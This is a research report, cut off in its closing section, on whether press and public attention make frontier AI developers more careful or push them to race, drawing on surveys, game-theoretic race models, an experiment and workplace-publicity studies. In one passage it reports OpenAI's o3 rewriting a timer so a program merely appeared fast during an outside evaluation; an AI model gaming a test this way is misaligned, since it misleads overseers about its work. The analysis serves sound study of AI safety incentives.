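# Does public attention make AI developers more cautious or less?

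## What the question asks and why it is hard to answer

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, these companies have had heavy press coverage and very large numbers of users. Observers disagree about whether this exposure makes them more careful or less, and there are sensible reasons to expect either.

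A well-known company with a nearly finished chatbot might have to choose between releasing it now and spending another three months on tests and repairs. The chatbot answers most questions well, but it sometimes invents facts and occasionally gives advice that could hurt someone who followed it. One prediction is that public attention will make the company wait. Reporters will try the chatbot on the first day, somebody will post its worst answer, and the embarrassment will spread to the company's other products. An obscure start-up with the same chatbot risks less, since hardly anyone would notice. The opposite prediction is that attention will make the well-known company go ahead. Millions of people will try whatever it releases, so being first is worth more to it than to the start-up, and if a rival launches during those three months, reporters will write that the company has fallen behind.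 Google was in roughly this position before ChatGPT appeared, and it hesitated.

The first prediction rests on the scrutiny effect, in which attention makes a developer more careful because people see and punish its failures. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers who must choose between profit and their users' safety will probably choose profit, unless unsafe products bring them a tangible loss. The paper considers the loss of reputation, which media coverage can cause.

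The second prediction depends on the competition effect, in which attention makes a developer hurry by raising the reward for being first or the harm from falling behind. In early 2026, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, an article on the news site Axios, described AI companies loosening their safeguards in a race to be first. It also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions. His warning is about rivals, though, and companies can race without public attention. The competition effect is real only if attention makes them race faster than they otherwise would.

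### Attention, fame and use

This report distinguishes public attention from name recognition and user base. Public attention is how much the press and the public notice AI or a given developer, and researchers measure it by news coverage, searches or polls. Name recognition is how widely the public knows a developer or its product by name. The user base is the number of people who regularly use a developer's products.

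Two American surveys from early 2026 show how much being well known can differ from being widely used. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters which technology companies on a list they had heard of. They included an invented company, Moros, to catch careless answers, and only 1.8% claimed to know it. A few weeks earlier, Pew Research Center had asked adults which chatbots they ever use, as reported in *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

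| Company | Voters who had heard of it (Alvarez and colleagues) | Its chatbot | Adults who ever use the chatbot (Pew Research Center) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96% | Gemini | 24% |
| Microsoft | at least 92% | Copilot | 17% |
| Meta | at least 92% | Meta AI | 14% |
| OpenAI | 74% | ChatGPT | 44% |
| Anthropic | 47% | Claude | 6% |
| xAI | 15% | Grok | 8% |

Nearly half of the voters had heard of Anthropic, but only about one in seventeen adults used its chatbot, Claude. In May 2026 the company ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in a poll that Axios (2026) publishes with Harris. Few of the people who thought well of the company can have based their opinion on using Claude.

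The comparison in the table is rough. One survey covered registered voters and the other covered adults. One also asked about companies while the other asked about products, and a person who knows Grok well may never have heard of xAI. Alvarez and colleagues did not ask whether people knew a company from using its products or from the news, and Anthropic was in the headlines at the time over a dispute with the US Department of Defense. The gap also appears when both questions concern the same product. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey of six countries, found that 22% of people had used ChatGPT in the past week. In the same survey, 73% had heard of it, according to the trade site PPC Land.

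People can use a developer's model without knowing the developer's name. Other companies pay to connect their software to the model through an API, an interface for programs, and their customers may see only those companies' brands. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) believe that much programming work has moved to this channel, which their user counts leave out. Other people come across chatbots in products they already have. The Reuters Institute thinks this is why Copilot, Meta AI and Grok have users more evenly spread across age groups than ChatGPT does.

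These differences matter for the two effects. A company that many people read about but few use faces scrutiny from reporters, but not from the millions of users who would encounter its chatbot's everyday faults. A company that supplies other companies may cause widespread harm while its customers take the blame.

### What counts as caution

Caution means giving up some speed, revenue or capability to lower the risk of harm, for example by testing longer, delaying a release or restricting access. A change that a company would have made anyway because it sells more subscriptions may well make the product safer, but it is little evidence of how much the company will give up for safety.

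Companies also make statements about safety, and most of these are cheap. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, in a 2023 brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, took from the study of international relations the idea of a costly signal: a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. They describe four ways in which a signal can carry a cost:

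- Tying hands: making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, in front of an audience that will hold the speaker to it.
- Sunk costs: paying from the start, for instance by building testing facilities.
- Installment costs: taking on an obligation that will cost something later, such as continuing verification.
- Reducible costs: paying up front for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models whose workings people can interpret.

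*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds a useful test, which it calls fakeability, of how hard it is to send the signal without doing what it stands for.

Public attention plays a direct part in the first of the four mechanisms, because a promise constrains a company only if somebody notices when the company breaks it. This applies to voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law enforces, and to safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic, which had a reputation as the most safety-focused of the large developers, rewrote its framework in early 2026. Axios reported that the company now promises to delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The old promise had not constrained the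 company very tightly. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and known problems. Some cards include findings that embarrass the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI's card for its o3 model included a test in which METR, an outside evaluator, asked the model to make a program run faster. The model rewrote the timer so that the program always appeared fast, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reward Hacking* (2025). Holding a model back also costs the developer sales, and is caution in the full sense whatever the motive. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a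 model it had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. The company gave access to a selected group of technology partners so that defenders could prepare, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

The evidence also involves a distinction between repairing faults that users can see and guarding against rare, severe harm. In May 2024 Google introduced short AI-written answers to searches, and one of them advised a user to mix glue into pizza sauce. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues describe how the answer spread on social media and then in the press, and how Google adjusted the feature after the backlash. Anyone could see the fault, a single screenshot could prove it, and fixing it improved the product. In contrast, users do not encounter the danger of a model helping somebody build a biological weapon in daily use. Precautions against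 that danger have no visible result when they work, and the company bears the burden immediately. A company could therefore be quick to fix visible faults and slow to guard against rare, severe harm. The pizza episode also shows that being one of the most famous companies in the world did not stop Google from releasing the feature with the fault in it.

### Three positions

On one view, public attention makes developers more cautious. The more people watch a company, the more trust and customers it loses when it fails, so press coverage can partly substitute for regulation where laws are missing. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues argue for a conditional version of this view. In their simulations, the media can push developers towards safe products, but not if coverage is too unreliable or safety is too expensive.

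Another view is that attention speeds developers up. It attracts users, who in turn attract investors, and both groups expect the next model soon. A company may think that the public will forget a scandal within weeks, but that customers lost to a rival probably won't come back.

A third position is that the effect depends on the kind of harm and on the firm's place in the race. Attention may lead companies to fix visible faults but do little to prevent rare disasters, and a company that is well ahead can accept delays that a company in third place cannot. Anthropic's clause about a "significant lead" makes the second condition explicit.

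The positions lead to different predictions. If attention only makes developers more cautious, better-known developers should be more careful about every kind of harm, and developers should test for longer and release later after a burst of coverage. If attention only speeds developers up, they should release sooner after such a burst. On the third view, a researcher who counts all safety measures together could find no effect, because more repairs in some areas would offset fewer precautions in others.

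### The growth of attention since 2022

The growth of ChatGPT's user base is the best-documented measure of how much has changed. OpenAI released the chatbot on November 30, 2022, as a "research preview", and more than a million people had registered by December 5. It reached 100 million monthly users within two months, according to Fortune (2025). Chatterji and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, had access to the company's records. They count more than 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. The last figure is nearly a tenth of the world's adults.

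OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. On July 31 it said it had passed one billion active users, later than it had hoped; an AFP report on CTV News mentions stronger competition from its rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) puts the original target at the end of 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, gives a figure of 1.2 billion a week. The figure was still about 1.2 billion in early December, when the company also reported more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026).

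These are the company's own numbers, and they count accounts or browsers, so one person can be counted twice. Some informal claims have also been higher than the recorded counts. In April 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "something like 10% of the world" used its systems a lot, which Fortune converted into about 800 million people. More than three months later, the company's researchers counted about 700 million on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Even allowing generously for such errors, the growth is very large.

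### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppose a researcher found that frontier developers test their models for longer in 2026 than they did in 2022. Public attention grew in those years, but so did most other things that could explain the change. Models became more capable, and a model that can break into computer systems gives its developer a reason to test for longer even without public attention. Governments began to write AI laws, including the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Funding grew along with the number of users. The trade publication Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI disclosed its 900 million weekly users while announcing a $110 billion funding round. A company with that much capital can pay for more safety work, but it also has more investors to satisfy.

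Some of these factors affect one another. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who joined ChatGPT early now send more messages than they used to, and they credit this partly to better models. Greater capability therefore increases use, and probably public attention too, but it also changes how dangerous the next model is.

Evidence of haste is no easier to interpret. Axios blamed competitive pressure for the weaker safeguards of early 2026, and that pressure may be enough to explain them without publicity. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing laboratories, each with private evidence about coming dangers. Even without public attention, both can set too high a threshold of risk for taking action because they fear losing their place in the race.

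Comparing famous developers with obscure ones does not remove the difficulty, because they differ in more than fame. Nearly every American voter knows Google, Microsoft and Meta, and knew them before they had chatbots. These companies also have large older businesses to protect and legal teams to protect them. Anthropic made safety part of its identity early on. If one developer is more careful than another, its wealth, its age or its founders' beliefs could be the reason, and there are too few frontier developers to separate these influences statistically. Developers with quite different name recognition also sometimes act alike. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice about an article in TIME, names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind as models to which companies restricted access because of cyber and biological risks. This suggests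 that the models' capabilities mattered more than their makers' fame, though two cases are thin evidence.

Caution can also attract public attention, rather than result from it. In its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios reported that within days Anthropic had risen to the top of Apple's App Store download charts. Anyone who later compared developers' downloads with their restraint would see the two together and could easily conclude that popularity had made Anthropic careful.

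The public record also covers some events much better than others. When a newspaper exposes a fault and the company fixes it, the press reports both events. Almost nothing is written when a company quietly cancels a launch or cuts a test short to meet a deadline. Collections of well-known scandals will therefore include many cases where the scrutiny effect worked, even if the competition effect is as strong or stronger out of public view.

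The most informative case would be a jump in public attention within a few weeks, while models, laws and funding stayed roughly the same. The surge in September 2026 comes closer to this than the slow growth of the preceding years, although it too happened while developers were racing each other.

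## What formal models predict

Because so much else changed along with public attention, some researchers use simplified mathematical models, in which they can change one factor and hold the rest fixed. These models can show under what conditions the scrutiny effect would outweigh the competition effect, or the reverse, but they cannot establish how real companies behave.

### Reputation as a bond

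The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in 1981, and Carl Shapiro in 1983, explained why a firm might maintain quality when buyers cannot judge a product before paying for it. A firm with a good reputation can charge more than its costs, and it loses this extra profit if buyers discover that it has cheated them. The prospect of this loss deters cheating only if the future profit is worth more than the gain from cheating now.

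Suppose a company's reputation will bring it $50 million of extra profit over the coming years, and skipping some safety tests would save it $20 million today. If the public is certain to find out, the company would lose more than it saves by skipping the tests. If there is only a one in four chance that the public finds out, the expected loss is $12.5 million, so the company would expect to profit from skipping them.

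Public attention should raise the chance of discovery, which favours the scrutiny effect. Its effect on the size of the bond is less clear, because attention raises both the future profit at stake and the gain from releasing early. If it doubles both, the balance does not change. The bond also does less to deter harms that are rare or hard to trace, or to restrain a company that expects no future profit unless it wins the race.

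### When press coverage makes safety pay

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' game explicitly includes the press as an intermediary between developers and users. In each round, one user meets one developer, who has made either a safe product or an unsafe one. Making a safe product instead of an unsafe one lowers the developer's payoff by c. If the user adopts the product, the developer gains b whether it is safe or not. The user gains u from adopting a safe product and loses h, which is larger than u, from adopting an unsafe one.

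Users cannot see which kind they face. Some always adopt and some never do. Others follow unreliable coverage, which is free and no better than a coin toss, and the rest follow reliable coverage, which costs them k and identifies the product correctly with probability q. These are the average payoffs:

| User's strategy | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Developer, safe product | Developer, unsafe product |
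|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −c | 0 |
| Always adopt | u | −h | b − c | b |
| Follow unreliable coverage | u/2 | −h/2 | b/2 − c | b/2 |
| Follow reliable coverage | qu − k | −(1 − q)h − k | qb − c | (1 − q)b |

In the first three rows, making a safe product leaves the developer worse off by exactly c, because these users adopt safe and unsafe products equally often. Only the last row offers a reward for safety. Users who follow reliable coverage adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, so safety brings the developer an extra (2q − 1)b from each of them. If x is the share of users who follow reliable coverage, safe development pays only when

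x(2q − 1)b > c.

With b = 4, c = 1 and coverage that is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), the share of users who follow the news (x) must exceed about 31% for developers to gain from being safe. Only the ratio of b to c matters, and Correia da Fonseca and colleagues use the same ratio in their main simulations. If coverage is right only 70% of the time, the required share doubles to 62.5%. If accuracy is 62.5% or lower, being safe brings developers no net gain even if every user follows the news.

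This condition depends on how many people change their behaviour because of accurate coverage, not on the amount of coverage. Users who adopt a product because they have heard its name give the developer b whether or not it is careful, so they add nothing to the incentive for safety. If fame brings in mainly such users, x falls and the developer has less reason to be careful. This is an inference, since the game has no measure of fame, but it means that public attention could weaken the scrutiny effect as well as strengthen it.

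The users' payoffs explain why the effect also wears off. In an example with u = 4, h = 8, k = 0.5 and q = 0.9, again in the proportions of one of the simulations, a user who always adopts gets 4 if every product is safe. A user who follows coverage gets 3.1, because getting the information takes 0.5 off the payoff and the user wrongly turns down a tenth of the products. Following coverage is better than adopting everything only while fewer than about 88% of products are safe. Beyond that point users stop checking, x drops below the level that made safety worthwhile, and developers start making unsafe products. Checking then becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats.

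Developers and users can also get stuck in a state where products are unsafe and nobody adopts them. With the same numbers, if fewer than about 30% of products are safe, users do best to adopt nothing, so a developer who makes a safe product bears the cost but gains no customers. In one pair of simulations, a population that began with half of its developers making safe products kept cycling, while one that began with 45% ended up with unsafe products that nobody adopted. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes under their main settings, and 38.6% ended in this state. When they simulated small populations whose members sometimes tried a new strategy at random, the populations regularly escaped it.

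An earlier model by Balabanova and colleagues (2025), which combined media with government regulation, also indicated that media can support the adoption of safe AI. Neither result is very informative about catastrophic risk. In the game without regulation, an unsafe product harms only the person who adopts it, as a bad medical chatbot might, and the game's authors say that harms to society as a whole would need a substantially different model. The game also builds in the scrutiny effect but leaves out the competition effect. The developers in it are not racing, because b stays the same however fast a rival moves.

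*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which developers can punish careless rivals. Careful developers pay for precautions and advance slowly, while careless ones advance faster but risk a disaster that wipes out all their gains. If carelessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast and the prize is large, carelessness spreads against society's interest whenever the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. At higher risks developers choose care without sanctions, and at lower risks society benefits more from speed. Careful developers can slow a careless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or the media, but this slows them down too. A strong enough sanction makes care prevail throughout the middle range, but it holds back useful innovation where the risk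 is low. Public attention would presumably make a report to the media easier to make and more damaging to the rival, although the paper does not vary the level of attention.

### A bigger prize for the winner

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how strongly the prize drives laboratories to race. In the model, several laboratories progress from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all of them. Going slower makes a catastrophe less likely because safety research has more time to catch up.

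A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. If one rule bound all the laboratories, they would accept the month whenever it reduced the total hazard by at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profit. A laboratory that decides alone requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate, r, is multiplied by N because each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger, 1/N of the total. The second term is the incentive to win the prize. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, so a racing laboratory requires about 33 times as much safety in return for a month of delay as a common rule would.

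| How decisive it is to arrive first | Computing power spent on capability | Months to complete | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Not at all | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The calculation therefore cannot establish that the prize drives real companies, but it does show how sensitive the pace can be to the advantage of arriving first.

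Public attention would most naturally enter the model here, although Gan does not include it. Attention raises κ if the first laboratory to reach a milestone gets the headlines and keeps the users who come with them. It would have little effect on κ if customers moved freely to whichever model was best that month. Attention also raises π if fame makes leadership more profitable.

Gan also models a requirement that every laboratory spend more on safety while the prize stays the same. Raising the safety share of computing power from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, but the laboratories respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. Public pressure that forced companies to do more safety work could likewise make models safer but bring them sooner.

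*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines a related problem, the timing of product launches. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. Each can launch now, which reveals whether the product is safe, or test it privately and launch later. The firm that launches first wins a larger share of the market, for instance because its users supply data that improves the product or find it hard to switch. When this advantage is large enough, both firms may launch too early, although they would earn more in total if both waited. In some cases there are two stable outcomes. Either both firms wait, or both rush because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

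In formal models, firms may also wait too long. A firm may hold back to learn from its rival's launch, and if both do this, products arrive later than would be best for the two firms together. As the products become more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from rushing to waiting for each other, and then to a point where neither would launch early even if they cooperated. Press coverage could plausibly push firms either way. Excited coverage of a coming launch gives each firm reason to expect the other to launch, while detailed coverage of a failed launch makes it more useful to go second.

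### More competitors

Attention may also bring new companies into the race, since a famous success shows investors that a market exists. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes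 a similar "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss.

Gan's calculations also show risk rising with the number of laboratories. Two laboratories devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50%, and four devote 95%, the most the model allows. If each new laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, this share can fall as laboratories join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

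None of these models includes publicity as a cause of entry, and publicity might instead prevent it. If the public associates AI with one product, investors may decide that a newcomer has no chance. Publicity also attracts money to existing firms as well as new ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

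### What rivals know about each other

AI companies learn about their competitors from the same news coverage that informs the public. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that such knowledge can be dangerous. Each team in the paper's model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

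Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, must choose one level of safety for every situation. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team can set its safety according to its lead. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, so the winner takes great risks when the front-runners are close. However, when capability counts for little and enmity is low, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

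In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a press that reported every benchmark result and every sign of a narrowing lead would make the race more dangerous. But the teams in that model choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms watch each other over time, and the conclusion changes. When the risk is high, each firm would like to stop if the other stops too. If both can see a stop immediately, they halt at a definite point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome, because a firm that stops alone cannot count on a timely response. But when firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster news can instead tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

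*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same authors, reaches a similar result about secret progress. In its model, two firms can speed up or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low, hold back when it is high, and can settle into either pattern when it is in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a long lead before its rival notices.

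Whether publicity helps therefore depends on what it reveals. Reporters can easily cover launches and benchmark scores, which show rivals who is ahead. They have a much harder time finding out whether a company has paused an internal project or is hiding a stronger model, which is the information that would help rivals stop together. Ordinary news coverage may therefore supply more dangerous information than useful information. This is an inference from the models, as the papers do not discuss the press.

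### Public warnings

A company can also attract attention by announcing that its own model is dangerous, but rivals may not believe it. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, rivals suspect the company of exaggerating to slow them down. Disclosing only the most alarming evidence can increase that suspicion. A warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the danger themselves. Wide coverage would spread the warning to more people, but it would not help a sceptical rival check it.

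A safety warning may lead a rival that believes it to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the example of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which warned defenders of a danger but also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had built a model capable of causing it. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In Ding's model, a laboratory with proof of a dangerous capability can either publish it, so that defenders can protect themselves, or stay silent. A rival that sees the warning may conclude that the laboratory has pulled ahead and bring forward its next project. More advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

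In Ding's model, if a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of accident, its voluntary warnings make the world safer overall, even though they spur the rival on, because it would otherwise have no reason to accept the disadvantages of warning. Outside rewards remove this guarantee, and Ding counts publicity among them, along with subsidies and legal protection. In the paper's numerical example, warnings with no outside reward lower the risk of an accident by 0.020 percentage points. A modest reward leads to more warnings and increases the reduction to 0.039 points. A large reward makes the rival speed up after every warning, and the risk rises by 0.077 points.

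Publicity for honest warnings could therefore do good in small amounts but harm in large ones. Ding's remedy is to also let laboratories report to defenders in confidence. In a version of the example with a fairly generous reward, this option cuts the share of public warnings that provoke a rival from 61% to 8%.

### The "Race to the Top"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that a prominent company can use competition to spread responsible practices. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a company's responsible practices to avoid losing out. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. He adds that customers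 and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei says that a leading company can do more to pull others upward, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he offers no comparison with what rivals would have done anyway.

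The first half of the argument fits the condition for safe development quite well if job candidates take the place of users. If enough candidates choose an employer by its practices, and can tell real practices from advertising, a rival gains by adopting any practice whose drawbacks are smaller than the benefit of the recruits it attracts. Publishing a safety test might be worthwhile on these terms, but giving up months of progress in a close race probably would not.

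The models differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the value of the prize and the number of laboratories. When one of three laboratories slows slightly, the others slow as well if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would keep without it, and speed up otherwise. With four laboratories, the threshold is eight times. When one laboratory slows a great deal, the others slow too, but by less.

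Amodei's concession also has a counterpart in Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing. When restraint holds in their model, the firm that is behind keeps racing, while the leader goes a limited distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A leader that pauses like this may lose its lead, and Amodei argues that its example has the most force when it is ahead.

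Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every laboratory, because each would gain by speeding up again. Amodei now proposes more than leading by example, and calls in an essay for legislation that would include speed limits on AI development.

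## Experiments, and publicity in other industries

Formal models assume that developers weigh gains against losses and choose the better option. Experiments can test whether people in a race behave that way, and records from other industries can show what publicity has done to safety. These industries have far more firms than frontier AI does, so researchers can compare firms that were exposed to publicity with similar firms that were not.

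### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each pair to play two companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned a player more in that round. If both players chose safe development, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

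Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half of the rounds faced a 30% risk.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of choices that were unsafe | Expected earnings if both players are always safe | Expected earnings if both are always unsafe |
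|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

In the 90% group, two players who always chose the unsafe option could expect to earn about an eighth as much as two who always chose the safe one. Participants in that group still made more unsafe choices than safe ones.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it played somewhat less safely than the others, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 participants in the 10% group and 24 of the 105 in the 60% group.

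The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round of each race. The clearest pattern was that players switched to unsafe development after their rival chose it. In the fullest version of the main analysis, a player who had just chosen safe development had 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if the rival had just done so. However, some pairs may have been less careful than others from the start, and their choices would look like imitation. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the ratio fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

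The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis excluded the player's first move. When a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the pattern was, if anything, the reverse, with players further ahead more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe their findings about rivals' moves and race position as exploratory, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

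Players may imitate a rival to earn more rather than out of fear. In the 60% and 90% groups, players who had to choose one kind of development for the whole race would earn most by choosing the same kind as their rival, much like the firms in Choi and colleagues' model of product launches.

The game had no press, customers or public, so it cannot measure the scrutiny effect. It also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a competitor. But it does offer some evidence about how people respond to news of a rival, because players saw the other's move and progress after each round, much as AI companies learn about each other's launches from the news. If people copy unsafe moves they can see, attention that makes such moves more visible could help spread them. A direct test would hide the rival's moves from some players, or let an audience take away part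 of an unsafe winner's prize. Even then, individuals playing for £2 might behave differently from companies with boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The strongest evidence that publicity can make firms safer comes from American workplaces. In May 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, introduced a common rule for publicising violations. When the penalties from an inspection exceeded $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. For example, a release from shortly before the change described a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, that lacked standard guardrails and faced $73,275 in penalties. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

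*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but OSHA would normally publicise only the first. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so firms could not easily keep their penalties below it on purpose. Johnson then checked whether publicity about one employer had changed the behaviour of other workplaces around it.

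According to Johnson's 2017 draft, a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Serious accidents at these workplaces also became less common. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. In the draft, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need at least 40 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release, and the published version raised the figure to 210. Such a large revision suggests that the comparison depends heavily on how it is calculated, but both figures are large for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1% of workplaces each year.

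Johnson also examined why employers responded to the publicity. After a press release about a neighbour, workplaces improved substantially in areas with strong unions, whether or not they had a union themselves, but did not improve in areas with weak unions. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. This finding is less secure than the main result because areas with strong unions differ from others in many ways. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes in a summary that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the effect.

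An OSHA press release also differs from ordinary news coverage because it reports what a government inspector found and reminds other managers that inspectors issue fines. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from fear of the agency rather than of bad publicity. Critical articles about an AI company might have less effect because no inspector is involved.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

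In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast a three-part report that used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection result as a letter grade in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but most customers had never seen the results.

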